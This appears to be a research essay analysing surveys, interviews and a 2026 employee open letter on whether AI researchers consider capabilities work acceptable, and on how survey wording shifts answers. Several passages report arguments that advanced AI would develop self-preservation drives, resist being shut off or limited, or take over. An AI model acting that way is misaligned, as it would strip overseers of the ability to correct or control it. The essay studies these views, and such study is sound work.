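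Researchers may also feel less responsible for harm that many people cause together. CSET asked 62 respondents who should deal with the negative consequences of new AI technology. Nearly all named national governments and 91% named companies. Most also named individual researchers, but ranked them as the least responsible. Someone who designs a weapon's targeting system can hardly avoid feeling partly responsible for its victims, while someone who makes models train slightly faster shares responsibility for the consequences with thousands of others. But if she thinks those consequences could include human extinction, even a small share might make her refuse. The proportion who would resign over capabilities research could therefore be higher or lower than the 31% who said they would resign, or threaten to, over autonomous weapons.

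## The 2026 open letter from AI company employees

No public survey appears to have asked a representative sample of staff at frontier AI companies, many of whom work on capabilities, whether they find such jobs acceptable. The nearest evidence is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that 1,134 employees had signed by the day it was published, 28 July 2026. They were still working for the companies that develop AI when they asked for a way to slow its development.

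### Polls of company staff

The few known polls of staff cover other subjects. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic asked 16 employees what its model Opus 4.6 could do, and relied mainly on their answers to argue that the model couldn't easily replace an entry-level researcher. Their answers don't show what they thought of building the model.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) developed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers the concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, and what happens when they do. The listed topics don't include whether the work itself is acceptable. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

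The survey's methods show why such polls are hard to run. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI includes trivial questions that only an insider could answer and looks for suspicious patterns in the responses. The survey page promises "no metadata collection" but also says that AIWI monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, which might worry employees who are nervous about taking part.

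### What the signers requested

The signers argue that leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They say society may need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They therefore ask the US government to back an international effort to develop the technology and the rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI research done by AI.

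The signatories don't ask for a slowdown now, and they don't say what should trigger one or who would decide. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that they had urged the government to slow AI down, which goes further than the letter's text. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had called it indefensible to build frontier models to gain skills or influence, praised the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He thought it attracted so many people because they could support preparing to act without agreeing that it was time to act, and because it didn't spell out the full existential threat.

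The signers' comments support his point. One Anthropic employee didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. A researcher at OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A Google scientist warned that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because careful planning would be better than improvising in a crisis. An OpenAI employee didn't want the US to slow down while its competitors advanced. These people would have given different answers to AI Impacts' question about pace, but each counts as one signature on the letter.

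OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI told Gold it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement on the need for such tools, "including the ability to slow it". Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately respond.

### Who signed

The copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir saved on the first day contains 867 names and 267 anonymous entries (*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, 2026).

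| Employer | Signers on 28 July | Share of all signers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The other signatories included people at Thinking Machines, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. The total had reached 1,324 by early August, according to Willison, who blogs about software and AI.

Several signers run the research that the letter is about, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, the stage that produces the base models behind its products, also signed. He wrote that AI had already significantly increased his team's rate of progress. Other signers work on safety, security, sales, recruitment or law. Many gave only "Member of Technical Staff" or no title, so the list doesn't show how many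 hold capabilities roles.

The share of staff who signed is also uncertain. Lee (2026) puts Google's workforce at about 187,000 in mid-2025, so

$$\frac{191}{187{,}000} \approx 0.1\%,$$

or about one employee in 980. But most people at Google don't build frontier models. If 5,000 did, and all the signers came from that group, the share would be nearly 4%. Lee says only that OpenAI's staff "runs into the thousands". Its 330 signers would be 11% of 3,000 employees or about 4% of 8,000. There is no reliable headcount for Anthropic, but its 533 signers would make up a majority only if it had fewer than 1,066 employees. With 4,000, they would be 13%.

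### Why a petition can't replace a survey

Employees could sign the letter but had no way to register disagreement. Those who didn't sign may have opposed pacing, wanted an immediate halt and found the text too weak, feared for their jobs, or never seen the letter. If OpenAI had 5,000 employees, its 330 signers would be 6.6% of them, and support for the request among all employees could be anywhere from 6.6% to 100%. A survey of 330 randomly chosen employees would have had a margin of error of about plus or minus five percentage points.

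Fear probably kept some people from signing. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves because they worried about their reputations. Almost a quarter of the signers chose to remain anonymous, though some may simply have wanted privacy. But at Anthropic there may also have been pressure to sign, since the chief executive and several cofounders did. Employees who joined them weren't defying their company's leaders, unlike the Google employees who protested against Project Maven.

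The number of signatures also depends on how a petition spreads. In February 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI circulated a petition against using their companies' AI for mass surveillance and for weapons that kill without human oversight. Lee counted 176 signers from Google and 47 from OpenAI while signatures were still coming in. *Pacing the Frontier* had only slightly more signers from Google but seven times as many from OpenAI. This difference doesn't mean that OpenAI's employees care seven times as much about pacing as about autonomous weapons.

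### Why sign and stay?

The signers themselves mostly describe a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all slowed down but nobody wants to go first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the same explanation. Suppose two companies can each slow down or race, and that these illustrative numbers show how good the outcome is for company A:

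| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 4 | 1 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1, although both would prefer 3. Learning that B would like to slow down doesn't help A, because A would still gain by overtaking B, so someone has to enforce the agreement.

But if racing ahead alone is so dangerous that it is worth only 2 to A, then A should slow down whenever it expects B to do so. The companies then mainly need to know each other's intentions. One Google engineer who signed the letter seems to have had this more hopeful version in mind, writing that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the US and the companies see that the others also want to slow down.

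The table explains why a company might keep going, but it is less clear that it excuses an employee. She might think her company is more careful than its rivals and that leaving would help them catch up. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, lists a race against "less responsible" developers among the reasons companies continue, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). However, the signers can't all work for the most responsible company, because they come from at least four competing ones.

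Others may stay because they think they can influence a company from inside, as several of the 80,000 Hours experts argued. The letter might be an example, since its signers got attention because they still worked in the industry, and two of their employers endorsed the request. But Amodei had signed it himself, so Anthropic may not have needed persuading. In September, some staff went further and urged top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). That month, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

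Self-interest could also explain why people sign and stay. Signing requires little sacrifice, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to stop working, and the jobs may soon become much more valuable. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion. Employees who own shares have an obvious reason to wait before leaving. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary) notes that people have often dismissed industry leaders' warnings as marketing, or as a way to get rules that favour the leading companies. But a real slowdown could make those shares less valuable, and one signer from OpenAI said he was "firmly opposed" to regulation that companies write for their own benefit.

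One person can have several of these motives. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal on LessWrong, suggests surveying frontier company staff about a conditional pledge. Each would stop work on advancing AI models for a set number of months if enough employees at every frontier company promised the same. The survey might help to separate the motives. The pledge should appeal to someone held back only by the collective action problem, because she wouldn't have to act alone, but probably not to someone who stays for the money.

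A refusal would still be hard to interpret. An employee who refuses might think her own work is harmless, or be unable to go without pay. If she is in the US on an H-1B work visa and loses her job, she has 60 days to find a new sponsor. The author also hasn't found a risk-free way to confirm where respondents work without alerting their employers.

### Resignations

Jacob Coxon signed the letter in July and resigned from Anthropic about six weeks later. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the danger but felt they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly.

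Two colleagues who also signed the letter publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Marks said he works on safety research there because he hopes it will make such an outcome less likely. The signer who left had been working on capabilities, which fits the view that the type of work matters, but three people are too few to establish it.

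Coxon urged researchers to "call for different conditions", which they could do without resigning. He didn't say that nobody should ever take a capabilities job. Nolan nevertheless describes his appeal as a call for others to follow his lead.

Ghaffary reports that several safety staff had also resigned from major AI companies in recent months. These resignations show that some people leave over such concerns, but not how many. Journalists rarely hear about engineers who leave quietly, or who seriously consider resigning but stay. After Coxon's announcement, one Anthropic employee told a group chat that "it's what we've all been saying". Only an anonymous poll could show whether nearly everyone shared that view.

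### A question for Anthropic's engineers

Someone proposed such a poll in an older LessWrong discussion. They guessed that Anthropic had 40 or 80 engineers and researchers at the time. One participant had worried that the company was hiring good engineers who wouldn't stop if its leaders thought AGI was getting too close. Another replied that the vast majority took existential risk seriously and would happily stop if the leadership told them to. To check this, the proposer wanted to ask staff who build large language models how likely they would be, from 1 to 10, to stop work for two years on full salary if Amodei asked them to and would otherwise fire them. A second version added that Anthropic and OpenAI both seemed to be one to three years from building AGI.

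The answers would help show whether Anthropic could carry out a pause without losing its staff. Comparing the two versions would also show whether engineers become more or less willing to stop as AGI gets closer. The proposer recognised that even a reassuring result might soon be out of date. If the company doubled in size every year and nobody left, seven eighths of its staff after three years would have joined since the poll.

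But the question wouldn't measure whether engineers think their work is acceptable. An engineer who answers 10 might feel guilty about her work, or might see nothing wrong with it and want two years of paid leave. One who answers 1 might love the work, believe that a less careful company would take the lead while Anthropic waited, or plan to join a competitor. Since Amodei makes the decision in the question, even if every engineer answered 10, that wouldn't show that any of them would stop without being asked.

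## How safety researchers and other AI researchers differ

No published study seems to have asked frontier AI company staff, academics and safety researchers whether capabilities jobs are acceptable, but several have asked more than one of these groups the same questions about risk or policy. Safety researchers are far more worried about AI risk than other AI researchers, as one would expect, since many of them chose the work because of that risk. Staff at frontier AI companies are harder to classify, because many expect AI to become extremely powerful, as safety researchers do, but are helping to build it.

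### Tools or agents

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, had 111 respondents with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, and about 10% answered. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for five of them:

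| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
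| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The column for safety researchers almost certainly covers only seven people, since all nine of its averages are multiples of one-seventh. Most of them had taken part in ERA, a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. Their answers on switching AIs off differ too much from the other groups' answers to be explained by chance, but seven people, mostly from one programme, can't represent the whole field.

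Field found two clusters of opinion. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that the risk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The first group also tended to want AGI sooner.

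The clusters are looser than these labels suggest. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at a correlation of 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many people also held views from both clusters. 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that those risks are overstated, so if everyone rated both statements, at least 20% agreed with both. These views are compatible, because someone can take a risk seriously and still think that others exaggerate it.

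Field also asked when humanity should build AGI, which the survey defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". About a third of the industry group (roughly five people) wanted rapid development.

None of this is about the respondents' own jobs. A capabilities researcher can agree that people like her should be concerned about catastrophe and still continue her capabilities work.

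### Does knowing more about safety make people worry?

Respondents who knew the vocabulary of AI safety were more concerned. Field asked about several terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI would pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, almost regardless of its main goal. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.

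People who knew this term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). The pattern was similar for scalable oversight, which means ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew it at least fairly well, 15% thought we could always switch AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

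But the seven safety researchers could have produced most of the −0.23 by themselves. Suppose that familiarity and concern were unrelated among everyone else. If a share *p* of the sample differs from the rest by *d*₁ on one question and *d*₂ on another, and the standard deviations are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the correlation across the whole sample is

$$r = \frac{p(1-p)\,d_1 d_2}{s_1 s_2}.$$

Safety researchers made up about 9% of respondents who gave an occupation. Their agreement that risks are overstated was about 1.7 points lower than the others' (standard deviation 1.19). If we assume that they were also 2.5 points more familiar with instrumental convergence, with a standard deviation of 1.3, these group differences alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2 between familiarity and that agreement.

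Even if the link between concern and reading about AI safety holds among other researchers, the concern may lead people to read. Someone who fears that AI could kill everyone has more reason to learn about instrumental convergence, and perhaps to apply for a safety fellowship, than someone who thinks AGI is impossible.

Field ran a small related experiment in which each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and then rated the statements again. The texts included an explanation of alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. Another, from the magazine WIRED, mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. Only 87 people got past this part, so each text had about 22 readers, and the experiment could easily have missed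 a moderate effect. Respondents also read for only five minutes, which is too little time to learn a field.

A long conversation may change some researchers' beliefs about AI risk. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and discussed the main arguments about risk with them. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates selected 92 of them at random from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. Gates (2022) reports in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that 82 of the 86 people contacted again five or six months later replied, and that 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. There was no comparison group, though, and a lasting effect could include becoming more sceptical.

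Gates's interviews are a better test of whether sceptics haven't heard the arguments. Only 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment. Among those who hadn't, 30 people, slightly more than half, accepted the argument about it once Gates had explained it. Just over 60% of those who already knew the term accepted it, so prior familiarity made some difference, but not much. Of the 95 people who responded, 40 never accepted the argument even though they had just heard it, so unfamiliarity can't be the main reason for their scepticism.

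### What researchers told Gates

Gates first argued that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. Nobody yet knows how to turn wishes like these into a mathematical goal that captures everything people mean. Gates then argued that highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them.

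Researchers were divided on both arguments. 55 people said at some point that the first argument was valid and 58 that it wasn't, so at least 18 said both within an hour. Many of these researchers were probably still working out what they thought.

Those who rejected the first argument gave several reasons:

- Developers will solve the problem in the normal course of building AI.
- Tests will catch failures before anyone releases the system.
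- Designers won't choose goals that cause this kind of trouble.
- Humans have alignment problems too, and alignment needn't be perfect.

The most common objections to the second argument were similar. People thought designers would avoid giving a system such incentives, or that humans or other AIs would monitor it. Seventeen of the 97 said they worried more about people misusing AI than about AI pursuing the wrong goals.

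Several of these objections also make a capabilities job easier to justify. If developers will fix alignment as they go along, then someone who makes AI more capable isn't using up time that safety researchers need, and may even help them. Someone who relies on tests to catch failures must also assume that her company will run good tests and delay a profitable product if it fails them. Many researchers also believed that companies, governments or society in general would keep things under control, which for an engineer at a frontier company means relying partly on her own employer.

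Gates also asked 55 of the researchers whether they would work on alignment themselves, and 13 were potentially interested. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. The others said that they had different interests and skills, that it wasn't their problem to solve, or that they would want to see examples of the danger in current systems. Gates thinks many took the question to mean whether they could make room for an alignment project close to their existing research.

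Agreeing to work on alignment is a much smaller commitment than giving up capabilities research. A researcher could turn down alignment work because she lacked the skills, or agree to a small alignment project while continuing to train larger models. The figure of 13 may also overstate interest in the wider group, because Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments.

Stated interest in alignment research didn't predict action very well either. In the follow-up, 15% said the interview had led them to do something new at work. None of them had said in the interview that they were interested in alignment research, though some may never have been asked.

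Gates's results give little support to critics who suggest that people worry about AI because they don't understand machine learning. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (a rank correlation of 0.37 in size, among 67 people), and those who rejected the arguments had a lower average h-index, a measure of how much other researchers cite someone's work. Gates checked many such relationships without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some may be chance. In Field's survey, safety researchers were slightly less familiar than the others with technical ideas from machine learning, but that result depends on very few people.

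### Staff at companies that aim to build AGI

Field's industry group doesn't separate frontier companies from ordinary ones. In April and May 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, surveyed experts inside and outside companies trying to build AGI. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports that 51 of the 92 invited experts replied. The analysis compared 25 from AGI companies, 13 from academia and 13 from civil society (think tanks and non-profits). Respondents rated 50 statements about what AGI companies should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

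One statement was that these companies "should pause the development process if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". Company staff rated it 1.4 on average and everyone else 1.9. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and 1.4 is closer to "somewhat agree" than to neutral. The statement is easier to support than a pause now, because respondents can decide what counts as "sufficiently dangerous". A company researcher who expects such capabilities in 20 years could give the same answer as a critic who thinks they already exist.

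Across all 50 statements, company staff were the most supportive, averaging 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. GovAI found both differences from the company group significant, but its test pooled the ratings of all the statements. The 51 experts gave 2,285 ratings, and one person's ratings tend to resemble each other, so the test exaggerates how certain the differences are.

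Company staff were less supportive of some forms of outside control. They gave 0.5 to the statement that companies should notify the government before deploying a powerful model, while academics gave it 1.5 and civil society 1.0. But they were more willing to let rival companies' researchers examine a model before release. Neither difference was statistically significant, and company staff may have known more about which practices would work.

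GovAI chose experts for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, so few of its respondents from AGI companies are likely to have held capabilities roles. Of the 33 experts who agreed to be named in *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 12 worked at AGI companies (11 at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic).

The survey item closest to the question about jobs was the statement that "a significant fraction" of company employees should work on safety and alignment rather than capabilities. Nobody disagreed. However, a significant fraction could mean 10% or 60%, and either would leave some employees working on capabilities. Both a respondent who thinks nobody should do that work and a company's head of training could agree with the statement.

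Field examined the differences between company staff and academics again in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). The three invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere.

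The interviews were about AI that can do AI research. Some people expect this to cause an intelligence explosion, in which each system builds a better successor faster than the last. Twenty of the 25 interviewees called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. Staff at frontier AI labs mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

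The two groups also described different workplaces. Everyone at a frontier company said that colleagues regularly discussed these scenarios and were encouraged to do so. Academics had often given the scenarios little thought. One PhD student said that someone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", although people in Silicon Valley discussed the same ideas freely. A professor described scepticism as part of academic culture.

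Frontier staff resembled the seven safety researchers in Field's earlier survey, who were much more likely than academics to think that existing methods could produce AGI. These results therefore don't fit a simple division between worried safety researchers and everyone else. Taking the prospect of powerful AI seriously may lead one person to join a frontier company and another to go into safety research, so we can't learn which of these jobs people consider acceptable by asking them whether AGI is coming soon.

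The sample is small, and the researchers found ten participants through recommendations and their contacts in MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, although they asked for people who might disagree. They also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to sort participants' views into categories for the charts. AI systems have improved a great deal since the interviews, and some of the academics may have become less sceptical.

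### A rough comparison of views on pace

None of these studies has enough safety researchers to measure how far their views on pace differ from those of other researchers. The AE Studio and AI Impacts surveys have more respondents, but they asked different questions:

| | Alignment researchers | AI authors |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | AE Studio, spring 2024 | AI Impacts, December 2024 |
| Respondents | About 125 | 1,580, though not all saw every question |
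| Question | Do you support "pausing or dramatically slowing" AI? | Which pace would make you most optimistic? |
| Result | More than 60% agreed | 34% chose a slower pace, including 9% "much slower" |

The gap is at least 26 percentage points if supporters of slowing down include everyone who preferred a slower pace, and about 51 if they include only those who chose "much slower". But part of the gap must come from differences between the questions, since only AE Studio asked about a policy. The surveys were also about nine months apart, and both are old for such a fast-changing field.

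The comparison is therefore too rough to give a meaningful figure for the gap between safety researchers and other AI researchers. The direction of the gap is more credible, because Field asked both groups the same question about when to build AGI, and the safety researchers were again more cautious.

### Safety researchers disagree with one another

Even in the AE Studio survey, up to 40% of alignment researchers didn't say they supported pausing or slowing down. More senior people in the field are divided too. In February 2026, the Centre for Effective Altruism surveyed attendees of its Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders and thinkers working on existential risk. It published the answers of the 59 who agreed to have them published.

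Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more. The question covered all causes, including nuclear war, so the median isn't directly comparable with the 10% that AI authors gave for AI alone. Some respondents thought permanent disempowerment might not be bad if whatever replaced us kept human values.

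Attendees also disagreed about alignment. Some wrote that it might be solvable and that developers had already dealt with much of the worrying behaviour in recent models. Others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's existence if the models were more capable.

Of the 59, 43 wanted the field to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to seize power. The group leaned slightly towards less effort on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because of those who expected AGI after 2032. This disagreement could affect how they judge a job. Someone who mainly fears misaligned AI would ask how much the job speeds up AI progress, while someone more worried about people seizing power might care more about who controls the company and what its leaders want.

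The published results include no question about jobs at AI companies. One respondent said that most AI safety fellowships act as internship programmes for these companies, "which is fine", but that the field should be doing more.

One commenter objected strongly that the survey's organisers had selected people largely for agreement with one set of views, common in effective altruism and a few associated research offices. The commenter guessed that this group represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Attendees had also received memos by prominent members of the group, several of which argued for more attention to human takeover. An organiser accepted that this could have had some effect, but replied that many attendees had probably thought about these questions long before, and that many had probably completed the survey before reading the memos.

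Another commenter listed five groups outside the dominant one, including academic machine learning researchers, people close to Pause AI (which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems), and people around Anthropic, who tend to be more favourable to racing. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented.

If that is right, the survey probably makes safety researchers look more united about capabilities jobs than they are. Supporters of Pause AI would presumably reject most of these jobs, while many people around Anthropic have taken one or work closely with those who have. A survey of a meeting with too few people from either group would miss much of the disagreement.

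An earlier survey was conducted for the 2023 Meta Coordination Forum, a gathering of people who run effective altruism organisations. Justen, Base and Li report that it went to 54 safety experts, including some at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that 19 replied. It asked which kinds of people the field needed, how the field should relate to effective altruism and what infrastructure it lacked. Respondents most wanted more experts in information security. The summary by Justen, Base and Li, the first of several, contains no question about whether to take jobs that advance AI capabilities.

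Even this small group, picked because staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism knew of them, disagreed about urgency. About five thought the next year or two offered an unusually good chance to make a difference, while about eight preferred to pace themselves because they expected such chances to last for five to ten years. Their answers on what share of effective altruism's money and talent should go to AI safety ranged from about 20% to 100%. Some proposed a ban or pause on AGI when asked what AI governance needed, but the others weren't asked whether they agreed.

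### Who joins, who leaves and who changes their mind

People at frontier companies may think differently from academics because of who takes these jobs, or because working there changes their views. Participants at the companies told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" in powerful AI often leave academia to join, and that working there was convincing in itself. One recalled colleagues comparing current systems with those of two and four years earlier, and revisiting old arguments that progress would stall, which had turned out to be false.

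A survey can give the same result whether people's beliefs affect which jobs they take or their jobs change their beliefs. Suppose 1,000 engineers receive offers and half of them think capabilities research is harmful. If 20% of the worried half and 60% of the others accept, and nobody later changes their mind, the companies end up with 100 worried engineers and 300 who aren't. They end up with the same numbers if 40% of each half accept and half of the 200 worried recruits then change their minds. In both cases, a survey of the new staff would find that 25% think capabilities research is harmful.

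Beliefs about how soon AGI will arrive and how dangerous it is can also affect where people choose to work, sometimes in opposite ways. Someone who expects AGI soon has more reason to join a frontier company, because she thinks the most important work will happen there. If she also thinks AGI is dangerous, she may avoid the company's capabilities teams but apply to its safety team. A company's staff could therefore be more worried on average than academics, even if its capabilities staff are less worried than its safety staff.

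This may help explain why surveys differ on whether people in industry are more worried than academics. Gates found no large difference in how readily the two groups accepted the arguments about risk, but notes that people in industry were more worried in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. In Field's 2025 survey, people in industry were slightly more inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. "Industry" can mean a frontier company or a firm that uses machine learning to predict sales, and the result may depend on how many respondents come from each. Field's industry group had only 14 people, so the difference there could also be due to chance.

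When a worried employee such as Coxon resigns, the average level of worry among the remaining staff falls, even though none of them has changed their mind. Field and colleagues interviewed four former frontier researchers, who had mixed views on how clear the path to automated AI research was, so people don't all seem to leave for the same reason or with the same beliefs.

Safety researchers and academics face similar pressures. A safety researcher who came to think the danger was small would lose the main reason for her work, and perhaps her funding. One frontier researcher said that academics couldn't discuss an intelligence explosion for fear of losing their funding. Some sceptical participants pointed out that frontier companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems will do, because they have to impress investors. None of these groups is a neutral standard for judging bias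 in the others.

The 80,000 Hours experts worried that employees would drift into believing that alignment will be easy. The interviews don't show whether this happens. Frontier staff took the risk of automated AI research seriously, but people can take a risk seriously and still become too confident that their own company will handle it well. Field and colleagues planned to open each interview by asking participants what had brought them to their work and what motivated them. The answers might have shown whether people's views on risk led them to their jobs, but the published results include no analysis of those answers.

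## How question wording changes the answers

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly varies the wording of a question about whether it is acceptable to take a capabilities job. CSET did something similar when it randomly varied the military contract its respondents were considering, but that compared projects rather than wordings. The best evidence on wording comes from AI Impacts, which randomly gave published AI researchers different versions of several questions about the future of AI. Some changes shifted the answers by decades, while one made no detectable difference.

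When two wordings of a question get different answers, the wordings may mean different things, in which case both sets of answers can be right. If the wordings mean the same thing, the researchers as a group have been inconsistent, and at least one set of answers must be wrong.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts asked about full human-level automation in two ways. One question asked when HLMI would be feasible, which requires machines to outdo human workers at every task. The other asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation. In both, AI Impacts told respondents to think about what was feasible, not what people would adopt, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. These are the years by which respondents gave each a 50% chance, from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*:

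| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap in years | 77 | 104 | 69 |

Even the smallest gap is larger than the biggest change between surveys, which was a 48-year shift in the forecast for full automation of labor between 2022 and 2023.

The answers look inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. AI Impacts doesn't know why respondents put it so much later, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests several possible reasons:

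- Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before the question about labor, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their answers later.
- Some people may think of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks.
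- Some may have answered about adoption despite the instructions.

If the assumption about science caused the gap, respondents were answering two different questions and may not have been inconsistent. If the warm-up questions caused it, the same people could have given a much earlier date if AI Impacts had left those questions out. AI Impacts could find out which explanation is right by putting the same assumption in both versions and dropping the warm-up questions for a random half of respondents.

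The gap could affect whether someone takes a job. An engineer who plans to spend two years at a frontier company before moving to safety research has far more time to spare if full automation is 93 years away than if HLMI is 24 years away. Someone advising her could quote either number as the view of AI researchers.

Surveys can also use the same term for different things. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked about "high-level machine intelligence" too, but they meant a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A machine could meet that standard long before it could do every task better and more cheaply than people, so a reader comparing the two surveys' forecast dates could mistake the effect of the different definitions for a change of opinion.

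### Asking for a date or a probability

AI Impacts also randomly assigned respondents to one of two answer formats. Half gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. In both formats, respondents gave three points on the same curve. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of being feasible within 20 years should answer "20 years" in one format and "50%" in the other.

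The 875 people who gave dates put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away on average, while the 837 who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Both groups had the same definition of HLMI, so their forecasts are inconsistent, but no individual respondent contradicted themselves because each saw only one format. The same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022. The researchers don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, which gives the usually quoted forecast of 24 years.

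Perhaps people are reluctant to give a high probability for any particular year, but nobody has shown that this is the cause. Some respondents clearly struggled with the questions about dates. The researchers discarded answers from 206 of 2,752 people because the answers implied that the chance of having reached a milestone would fall over time, which is impossible.

Even so, respondents had clearly moved towards earlier dates. The later of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was still sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. A survey about jobs that asked similar people the same imperfect question every year could likewise show whether opinion was changing, even if nobody knew exactly what the percentage meant.

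### Three questions about extinction

In 2023, each respondent also received one of three questions about the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment:

| Cause or period in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

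Adding a time limit changes the question's meaning, and the estimates fell when it was added. They should have fallen, because a catastrophe within 100 years can't be more likely than one at any time.

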